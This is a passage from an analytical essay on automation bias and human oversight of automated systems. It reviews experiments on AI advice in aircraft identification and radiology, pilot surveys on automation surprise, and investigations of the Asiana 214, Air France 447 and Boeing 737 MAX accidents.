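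Random advice does the most harm when the person receiving it is fairly accurate. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and gives way to two-thirds of random objections will be right only about 57 per cent of the time. But the participants were relying on a brief memory and had nothing better to check the robot's opinion against, so giving way was not foolish if they assumed it had seen the images more clearly. The experiment shows that people can abandon a correct decision about a target because a machine with no information disagrees, although no lives depended on their answers.

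In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback and then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and they randomised whether its advice was right.

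Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the picture was harder, and less often if they had done well in practice. With AI advice, people who had got every practice picture right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

Experience with AI had a less obvious effect. In the researchers' statistical model, when an AI advised them, people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

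However, switching often improved the answer, so the rate of switching does not measure automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so most had little reason to trust their own judgement. The high end of the curve also represents few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

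Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence for the researchers' interpretation. The share of their switches that led to the right answer rose with their background in AI, from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They left out the harder pictures, which hid one of the identifying features, so that participants could check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent.

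The paper also reports adjusted probabilities of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, roughly twice the unadjusted figures. They come from a regression that used only rounds in which the AI was wrong. The unadjusted figures seem to include rounds in which it was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Each participant had five easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four-ninths of all rounds, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516 and describes them as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but there should have been only about half that many contradictions.

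The table shows the paper's counts and what they imply if half of the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
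| As a share of rounds with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The higher pair of figures is the better measure of how often people follow a computer when it is wrong. Even these figures probably underestimate how often people gave up a correct answer, because some participants were already wrong before the AI agreed with them. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the easy rounds, cadets gave up about 10 per cent of their correct answers after wrong advice and the public about 35 per cent. This is only a guess, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

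The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because many of the cases counted as rejections of correct advice must be rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The paper reports that participants rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds, and it counts 229 such cases among the cadets. For all 229 to be rejections, cadets would have had to start with a wrong answer in at least 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice, but they got 77 per cent right in practice.

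Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But if it also counts agreement, it doesn't measure distrust. It then doesn't support their conclusions that aversion was more common than automation bias and that cadets were as prone to aversion as the public. It also doesn't show how often people overrule a computer that is right.

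The difference in following wrong advice looks more solid. In a regression that adjusted for sex, age, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than the public's. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain this, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI, but background in AI did not significantly predict errors in the regression, so AI lessons are not an obvious explanation.

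Cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft, and so had less reason to change their answers. The regression adjusts for the practice score, but five pictures are a poor test of skill. If people of equal ability got half the pictures right on average, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The standard deviation of the public's scores was 25 points, so most of the variation may have been luck, and adjusting for the practice score would leave much of any difference in skill unaccounted for.

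The samples differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widespread and their mistakes well known. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The 236 cadets were the 45 per cent who responded to an emailed invitation offering a small amount of course credit.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested, while the label made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The experiment did not test whether officers' trust follows a system's actual record, which an army would want to know.

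The study also did not test errors of omission. Participants always identified the aircraft themselves before receiving the AI's advice, and in rounds without advice they could not revise their answer. An officer who reviews only the targets that software flags does not form her own answer first, so she may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

### Good advice that people use too little

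In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who first saw how the model had performed, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

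These participants had to choose one forecaster in advance, whereas a doctor can decide in each case how much weight to give a program's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays. Each radiologist estimated the probability of disease, sometimes with an AI's estimate, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of the conditions.

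The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would rate the patient with the condition as more likely to have it about 85 per cent of the time. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 88 per cent. But showing radiologists the AI's estimate did not significantly improve their average accuracy, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. Seeing the estimate made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their accuracy.

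Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both came largely from the same X-ray. In simplified form, a radiologist's final odds that a patient is ill are

*O* × *h* × *a*^*b*,

where *O* is the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray, *h* is the strength of the evidence she sees, *a* is the strength of the AI's evidence and *b* is the weight she gives it. If the AI has found something independent, *b* should be 1. If it has only seen what she has already seen, *b* should be 0.

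Suppose 10 per cent of such patients are ill, which makes *O* equal to 1/9, and she sees a shadow that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. The odds rise to 4/9, a probability of 31 per cent. The AI then reports evidence that is also four times as common in ill patients:

- If it has seen the same shadow, the answer should stay at 31 per cent, but a radiologist who counts it as new evidence will say 64 per cent.
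- If it has found something she missed, 64 per cent is correct.
- If she always uses a weight of one half, she will say 47 per cent both times, which is too high in one case and too low in the other.

A radiologist can rely on the AI too much for one patient and too little for the next. Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only gave the AI's estimate too little weight would still do better with it than without it. The estimate can do harm when they also count the same evidence twice. Unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, the researchers recommend sending most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, which would give the AI the final say for some patients.

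In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast X-rays that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of them wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

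The two results are compatible. Even a radiologist who gives the AI less weight on average than it deserves will be pulled toward a wrong answer if they give a wrong suggestion any weight. Someone deciding whether to introduce such a system needs to know how much damage wrong advice does, which Dratsch's experiment shows, and whether people use a real system's mixture of good and bad advice well, which Agarwal's shows.

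### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The pairs tended to lose performance on tasks that involved making decisions and gain it on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

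A person and an AI together also tended to do better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The supervision model predicts the second result if people cannot tell the AI's rare mistakes from its many correct answers. A likely reason for the first is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising which advice to reject.

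Even so, an organisation may have reasons not to let the better of the two decide alone. It may not know in advance which is better, especially in conditions that differ from the tests. The meta-analysis also averages over many tasks, most of which did not involve killing or injury. A pair that makes more errors in total might still make fewer disastrous ones. For example, an officer's veto over air strikes can be worth having even if she often uses it wrongly. But the finding does count against the common assumption that adding a person to an accurate system must make it safer.

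### What decides which error appears

People seem to trust a machine too much when its mistakes are rare and hard to see, and too little after watching it fail. Participants in Dietvorst's experiment saw the model's errors before choosing, whereas a pilot whose automation silently misses an event may never find out. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, matching the 1993 experiment on complacency. A better system may therefore lead people to check less until its first obvious failure, and then reject it too often.

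People check automation less when they are busy with other work. The 1993 participants monitored it well when they had nothing else to do. But time and attention don't guarantee that people will use advice well. Agarwal's radiologists had no explicit time limit and took slightly longer when they had the AI's estimate, yet they still combined it badly with their own estimates.

This may be because the AI's estimate was hard to check. A student using a flight simulator could compare the aid's instruction with a gauge that was always right. A radiologist who disagreed with a probability of 60 per cent had nothing comparable to consult, and the AI did not show which part of the image had produced the estimate. She could not tell whether it reflected something she had missed, so she had to guess how much weight to give it. The nine-country experiment is consistent with this explanation, since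 people switched more often when the pictures were harder to identify.

How stakes affect reliance is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people grow more cautious about algorithms as a decision becomes more important. Yet Holbrook's participants followed random advice in more than half of the cases where they disagreed with it, even though the simulated decision was whether to kill. Neither finding shows what an officer would do in a real strike. She may check more carefully because someone could die, or defer to the computer to avoid blame for overruling it.

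The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but in the experiment on crews by Skitka and colleagues, training about the bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. This is probably because a recommendation prompts the pilot to check it against the instruments, whereas nothing prompts him to check when the automation gives no alert. He would have to keep scanning the instruments as if he had no automation, and then it would save him little work.

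## What pilots report: surveys and incident files

Experiments show how pilots respond when researchers plant a problem, but not how often the automation surprises them in ordinary flying. To estimate that, researchers have mostly surveyed pilots or read the incident reports they file.

In the 1980s Earl Wiener spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. For most of them, the 757 was their first aircraft with a computerised cockpit. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) found that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. About 55 per cent said the automation still surprised them after more than a year on the aircraft, a result that later researchers often quote. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*,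 Wiener wrote that the equipment worked "as advertised" and was highly reliable, so breakdowns probably don't explain most of these surprises.

A decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots at another US airline. The answers closely matched those in Wiener's survey, although these pilots had on average more than twice as much experience of automated aircraft. The researchers also asked whether pilots always consulted the display that shows the autopilot's mode. Several admitted they did not and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Only 562 of the 2,909 pilots who received the questionnaire returned a usable reply, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

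Sarter and Woods collected pilots' descriptions of particular surprises, first on early computerised aircraft in 1992 and then on the Airbus A320 in 1997. Such accounts show what kinds of surprise occur, but estimating how often they happen also requires knowing how much the pilots flew.

### How often surprises happen

In *Automation surprise*, a Dutch survey of 200 airline pilots, De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. The typical pilot made 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. The rate per flight could be nearly twice as high, because each flight has two pilots and they may not be surprised by the same things.

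The researchers asked each pilot about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Many of these events were probably trivial. One pilot explained that if the crew programs a new approach while already flying the approach, the aircraft can turn back towards the starting point. He understood why, but it still surprised him for a fraction of a second.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, report from the same survey that 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed. Only one damaged the aircraft. A pilot would therefore have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. At that rate, an airline with 3,000 pilots could expect about 1,000 such reports a year, though some would describe the same event.

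*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (2022) gives a similar figure for a narrower problem, in which the pilot is wrong about which mode the automation is in. The 145 pilots surveyed averaged two such confusions a year, and a third had none. The average is less precise than the published margin of 0.4 suggests, because pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3", and I can reproduce the average of 2.01 only by counting each range as its midpoint. The survey took place in June 2021, so the previous year fell during the pandemic, when many pilots flew less than usual.

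Most of the Brazilian pilots flew the Boeing 737, and the three modes that confused them most often all belonged to its vertical navigation system, which controls climbs and descents. The paper describes how one of these confusions can arise:

1. The computer plans a descent path using the forecast wind, and the aircraft follows it in path mode.
2. An unexpected tailwind carries the aircraft above the path. The computer lets the speed rise, up to a limit, to get back down to it.
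3. If this cannot keep the aircraft within 150 feet of the path, the computer switches to speed mode and abandons the path.
4. The aircraft may then cross the next point too high, unless the pilots notice and slow it down or steepen the descent.

Pilots get a message that they need more drag, but only once the problem has developed. The most common consequence of mode confusion in the survey was having to correct the vertical path, which 40 pilots mentioned. Twelve mentioned having to abandon an unstable approach. One mentioned an accident but gave no details.

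More than half of the pilots with over 12,000 flying hours reported no confusion in the previous year, compared with 12 per cent of those with under 4,000. Experience may help pilots understand the modes, but some experienced pilots may simply notice fewer surprises. Pilots with more hours did no better when Mauro and colleagues asked them to explain surprises.

### Inattention or misunderstanding

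De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. In the first, from Parasuraman and Manzey's review of complacency and automation bias, a pilot trusts the automation too much, stops paying enough attention and loses track of what it is doing. In the second, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, a pilot fits what he sees into his current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker connect this explanation with Woods and Sarter's view of surprises as breakdowns in coordination.

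They derived three pairs of predictions and compared them with the pilots' answers.

| | If inattention is the cause | If misunderstanding is the cause | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Falls considerably | Need not fall | No change for 59%, a large fall for 9% |
| Who discovers it | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot 89%, an alarm 7%, a colleague 5% |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | System malfunction in 63% of events |

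De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers supported the second explanation on all three points. I think the support is weaker. A pilot who has three surprises a year, most of them harmless, has probably already allowed for them in how much he trusts the automation, so another one need not change that trust, even if inattention caused it. A pilot can also discover a surprise himself after paying no attention for the previous five minutes.

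The answers about causes are the hardest to interpret. De Boer and Dekker treat "system malfunction" as a sign that the pilot misunderstood the system, because real malfunctions are rare in aviation. The pilots didn't say this, though it may often be right. De Boer and Dekker also report lack of knowledge as a cause in 19 per cent of cases and too much trust in 12 per cent, but these figures do not seem comparable. The 12 per cent is a share of the 315 reasons pilots gave, while the 19 per cent appears to be a share of the 180 events, or about 34 cases. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, since they cited it 38 times, equal to 21 per cent of events.

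Pilots may misunderstand the automation or check it too seldom, and the same pilot can do both. The simulator evidence better supports misunderstanding, since nine pilots looked at the label for the wrong mode and still did not change the mode.

### Reports to the authorities

American pilots can also send voluntary, confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) retells some of them. In one, a first officer cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of the mode that held the altitude and into a climb. Light turbulence hid the change, and the aircraft rose about 300 feet before he brought it back down. In another, turbulence from the aircraft ahead changed the mode that was steering a turn. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off their assigned heading.

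Trippe and Mauro found 234 automation surprises among 558 automation-related reports to NASA from 2012. In 64 per cent of these surprises, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In the Dutch survey, only about 10 per cent of surprises led to an undesired state. The difference may partly reflect how the cases were collected, because the Dutch pilots described their most recent surprise, however small, while pilots who write to NASA are more likely to describe one that went wrong.

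The two sources also differ in who noticed the problem. Air traffic controllers discovered none of the surprises in the Dutch or Brazilian surveys, but in Trippe and Mauro's reports they noticed 20 per cent of them before the pilots or at the same time. One likely reason is that filing a report can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation, so pilots have more reason to file one when a controller has seen them go off course. Pilots answering a survey may also find it easier to remember the problems they caught themselves.

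Reports are more useful for showing how surprises begin. Trippe and Mauro could identify a starting point in 213 cases, and two-thirds of these involved a pilot's error in operating the automation. In about half of those, though, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from a controller. For example, a controller changes the route, the pilot mistypes it, and the aircraft later turns the wrong way. More than half of all surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when such instructions are frequent, compared with 13 per cent in cruise. About a quarter of the 213 cases began with a fault in the automation or another aircraft system, which is another reason to doubt that nearly all the malfunctions in the Dutch survey were misunderstandings.

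### Official reviews

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on a review by US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers of 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports to NASA and data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The group found that pilots still confused autopilot modes and made errors programming the flight computer. Some also relied too much on the automation and were reluctant to intervene. But pilots often dealt with risks before any harm resulted, and the group noted that the aviation system depends on this.

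According to Avi-Go's news article *Automation Surprise*, the review found that surprise played a part in 23 per cent of the accidents and 45 per cent of the incidents, and that pilots had selected the wrong mode in 27 per cent of the accidents. Errors in manual flying were more common, at 60 per cent of accidents. These figures are second-hand, but the first three match whole numbers of cases: six of the 26 accidents, nine of the 20 incidents and seven of the 26 accidents.

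The group selected cases that involved managing the flight path, so these figures are not shares of all airline accidents. The samples are also small. Seven cases out of 26 are compatible with a true share of about 12 to 48 per cent.

In a more recent briefing, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US body that deals with private and other non-airline flying, warned that automation can contribute to accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. According to AVweb, the committee said an autopilot can hold its heading or altitude while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced, much as Bainbridge's level controller hides a leaking tank. The committee estimates that pilots fly controllable aircraft into the ground about 40 times in a typical year and that about half of these accidents are fatal, but the total includes accidents that had nothing to do with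 automation. It also can't be applied to airlines, where a second pilot can catch the problem.

### Surprises that nobody reports

A change in the number of reports may reflect a change in how often pilots report surprises rather than in how often surprises happen. If surprises fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 10 to 20 per cent, reports rise from 100 to 160. An airline that encourages its pilots to report problems could therefore look more dangerous even as it becomes safer.

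NASA tried to avoid this by interviewing thousands of pilots about both the events they had experienced and their hours flown. But the National Academies pointed out that the survey of airline pilots did not limit its questions to airline flights, so the answers could include trouble in a private plane. Observers on ordinary flights offer a better basis for a rate, because the number of flights is known and an observer may notice what the crew misses. But pilots may be more careful when they are being watched, as in a simulator.

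Surveys and reports also leave out surprises that pilots might have had if they had been paying attention. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research indicating that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one on the display. Most of these changes are probably harmless, and pilots may have expected many of them. But a pilot who misses an unwanted change and happens to select another mode before the change has any effect would not know to report it.

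The Dutch pilots could describe only surprises that somebody had noticed, so the 89 per cent who discovered their latest surprise themselves cannot be used to estimate *c*, the share of the computer's errors that a supervisor corrects. The surveys suggest that surprises are a normal part of airline flying and crews usually notice them and recover without harm. But the surveys exclude pilots who died after a surprise, so evidence about the worst cases has to come from accident investigators.

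## Air accidents in which crews misread or fought the automation

US aviation rules give the pilot in command "final authority" over the operation of an aircraft. The crews of Asiana flight 214, Air France flight 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners all had that authority when they crashed, and the investigators' reports explain why it did not prevent the crashes. In 2025, a JetBlue Airbus suddenly dropped its nose, and its crew had no time to use their authority.

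### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The runway's glideslope beam was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777 and had flown it for 33.5 hours. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, sets out the sequence from the full report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator:

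1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which he expected to steepen the descent.
2. He had already set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if he abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power.
3. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.
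4. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it no longer controlled the speed.

A label on the display changed to show hold mode, but neither the two pilots nor the relief first officer behind them noticed. The pilot who had selected a speed of 137 knots believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain that speed. The engines stayed at idle for more than a minute while the aircraft slowed.

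The table shows the end of the approach. Its last three times come from AIN's *Asiana 214* and Lacagnina, and the first two are estimates based on the aircraft's speed and distance.

| Seconds before impact | Height and speed | What the crew could see or hear | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 35 | 500 feet, 137 knots | Correct speed and nearly correct height, but idle engines and a fast descent | Continued |
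| About 20 | 219 feet, about 130 knots | Four red lights beside the runway, meaning much too low | Raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further |
| 11 | 120 knots | Low-speed alert | No immediate change of power |
| 7 | About 110 knots | Speed still falling | The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward |
| About 3 | 39 feet, 103 knots | Stick shaker | The instructor called for a go-around |

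The tail struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died. Boeing had designed the low-speed alert for cruise, when a crew has plenty of height to recover. On an approach it came too late, because idling engines take several seconds to deliver full power.

Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at 500 feet because the descent was too fast and the engines were at idle. The crew was wrong to continue, but the NTSB noted that airline crews continue about 97 per cent of such unstable approaches to a landing.

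The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the accident mainly to the crew. They mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. The report also cites the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, Boeing's inadequate description of them, gaps in Asiana's training, and fatigue as contributing factors.

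The pilot was relying on a 777 feature that adds power automatically when speed falls dangerously low. The feature worked when the autothrottle was off but not when the autothrottle was in hold mode. An NTSB investigator quoted in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* said the feature would probably have raised the power 20 seconds before impact if it had been active, which might have prevented the accident. According to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*, the US regulator had urged Boeing in 2011 to make the feature work in every mode on the 787.

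The crew also nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors resets the autothrottle to hold the selected speed. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* records that the crew switched off one and then the other, but never had both off at once. Boeing's manuals for 777 pilots did not mention this effect.

Other pilots shared the misunderstanding. In an article from Informa Markets, a participant in the investigation recalls the head of 777 training at a large US airline saying that crews did not understand hold mode well. Four years after the crash, the participant asked a United Airlines captain about it on a 777 flight, and the captain gave the wrong answer.

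Yet 777s had flown since 1995 without a crash that killed a passenger. If many pilots misunderstood the mode and hardly any crashed, most must have avoided the situation or noticed their speed falling. The misunderstanding explains why this pilot expected the automation to maintain his speed, but not why three people in the cockpit failed to watch the airspeed, which was displayed the whole time. The NTSB's summary of its full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), suggests one reason. Asiana encouraged pilots to use all the automation available, and the NTSB thought this pilot would most likely have noticed the speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more often.

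### Air France 447

The Asiana pilot wrongly thought the automation was helping him. On Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, the automation signalled that it was handing over control. The captain had left for his rest a few minutes earlier, and the two co-pilots in the cockpit lost control of the aircraft, which crashed.

At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust control, and switched to a set of control rules called alternate law. The pilots' controls still worked, but the aircraft no longer prevented them from stalling it.

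The aircraft had been flying normally a moment before. If the pilots had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, they would have had reliable speeds again in about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never referred to it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after leaving cruise. All 228 people on board died.

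The stall warning became misleading later in the descent. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. The flight director also reappeared at times with a command to raise the nose.

It is harder to establish what this crew believed than in the Asiana case, because none of the crew survived. Their recorded conversation shows that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, considered it possible that the co-pilot thought they were flying too fast, in which case raising the nose would have made some sense.

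AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's account of the causes, which starts with the blocked probes and the "inappropriate control inputs" that followed. The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that problem or recognised the stall. According to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, the BEA attributed the excessive inputs to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude. This fits the experiment by Landman and colleagues, in which pilots followed a stall procedure less well when the stall surprised them.

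Airbus and Air France had known of deficiencies in the probes, and the airline had begun fitting replacements two days before the crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had studied earlier icing incidents and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

The BEA also examined 13 earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise. None crashed, and most stayed close to their altitude, although several crews did not follow the official procedure. The crew of Air France 447 did worse than others in a similar position. But 13 safe outcomes are too few to show that the danger was small, because they are consistent with crews losing the aircraft in as many as one in five such events.

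The computers had good reason to disconnect, and the stall warning was right when it first sounded, but the crew failed to act on this correct information. This accident therefore also differs from the usual picture, in which a person fails to catch a computer's mistake. The crew's error would have counted towards *w* (correct outputs overruled) rather than *c* (errors corrected).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

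In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots recognised almost at once that the aircraft was misbehaving, and they spent minutes fighting software that was wrong.

Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System. When the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it took the angle from a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, this happened:

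1. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
2. The pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel and use them to tilt the stabiliser back. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it, as it would have stopped other automatic trim movements.
3. About five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.
4. To end the cycle, the crew had to turn off two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

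Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty second-hand sensor. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, and an automated system called MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes without knowing it existed. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea within about a minute, killing all 189 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* puts the crash at about 13 minutes after take-off.

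The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes their criticism of the reliance on one sensor. Another factor was that the aircraft manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS. This omission "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems", according to a passage quoted in The Independent.

AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing's safety analysis assumed a quicker response, following official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing therefore rated a false activation as a "major" hazard, well below "catastrophic". The designers had in effect assumed that *c* was close to 100 per cent, and the rating depended on that assumption.

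The NTSB found a general weakness in how regulators let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses to faults. Pilots can often respond quickly to one clear fault in a test, but the Lion Air crew faced several alarms at once, some of which pointed to other problems. The NTSB later recommended diagnostic tools to help pilots respond to simultaneous alerts.

A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and completed the flight. They did not record the shaking column or the procedure in the aircraft's log, so the next morning's crew did not learn of either. This shows that a crew could overcome the fault without knowing about MCAS, but it took three pilots, including one with no flying duties.

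After the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to cut the power. An internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee later published, estimated that without a software fix the worldwide fleet would still have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. That estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

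Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, and killed 157 people. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but the engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The crew switched the motor's power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground within about half a minute.

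Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The Ethiopian report attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's failure to reduce power and to trim enough before using the cut-off switches. Both can be right, because a crew that had done everything in the best order would probably have survived, but Boeing should not have built an aircraft in which one bad sensor could make survival depend on that.

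### The A320 upset of October 2025

JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air on 30 October 2025 when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The plane lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* estimates that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

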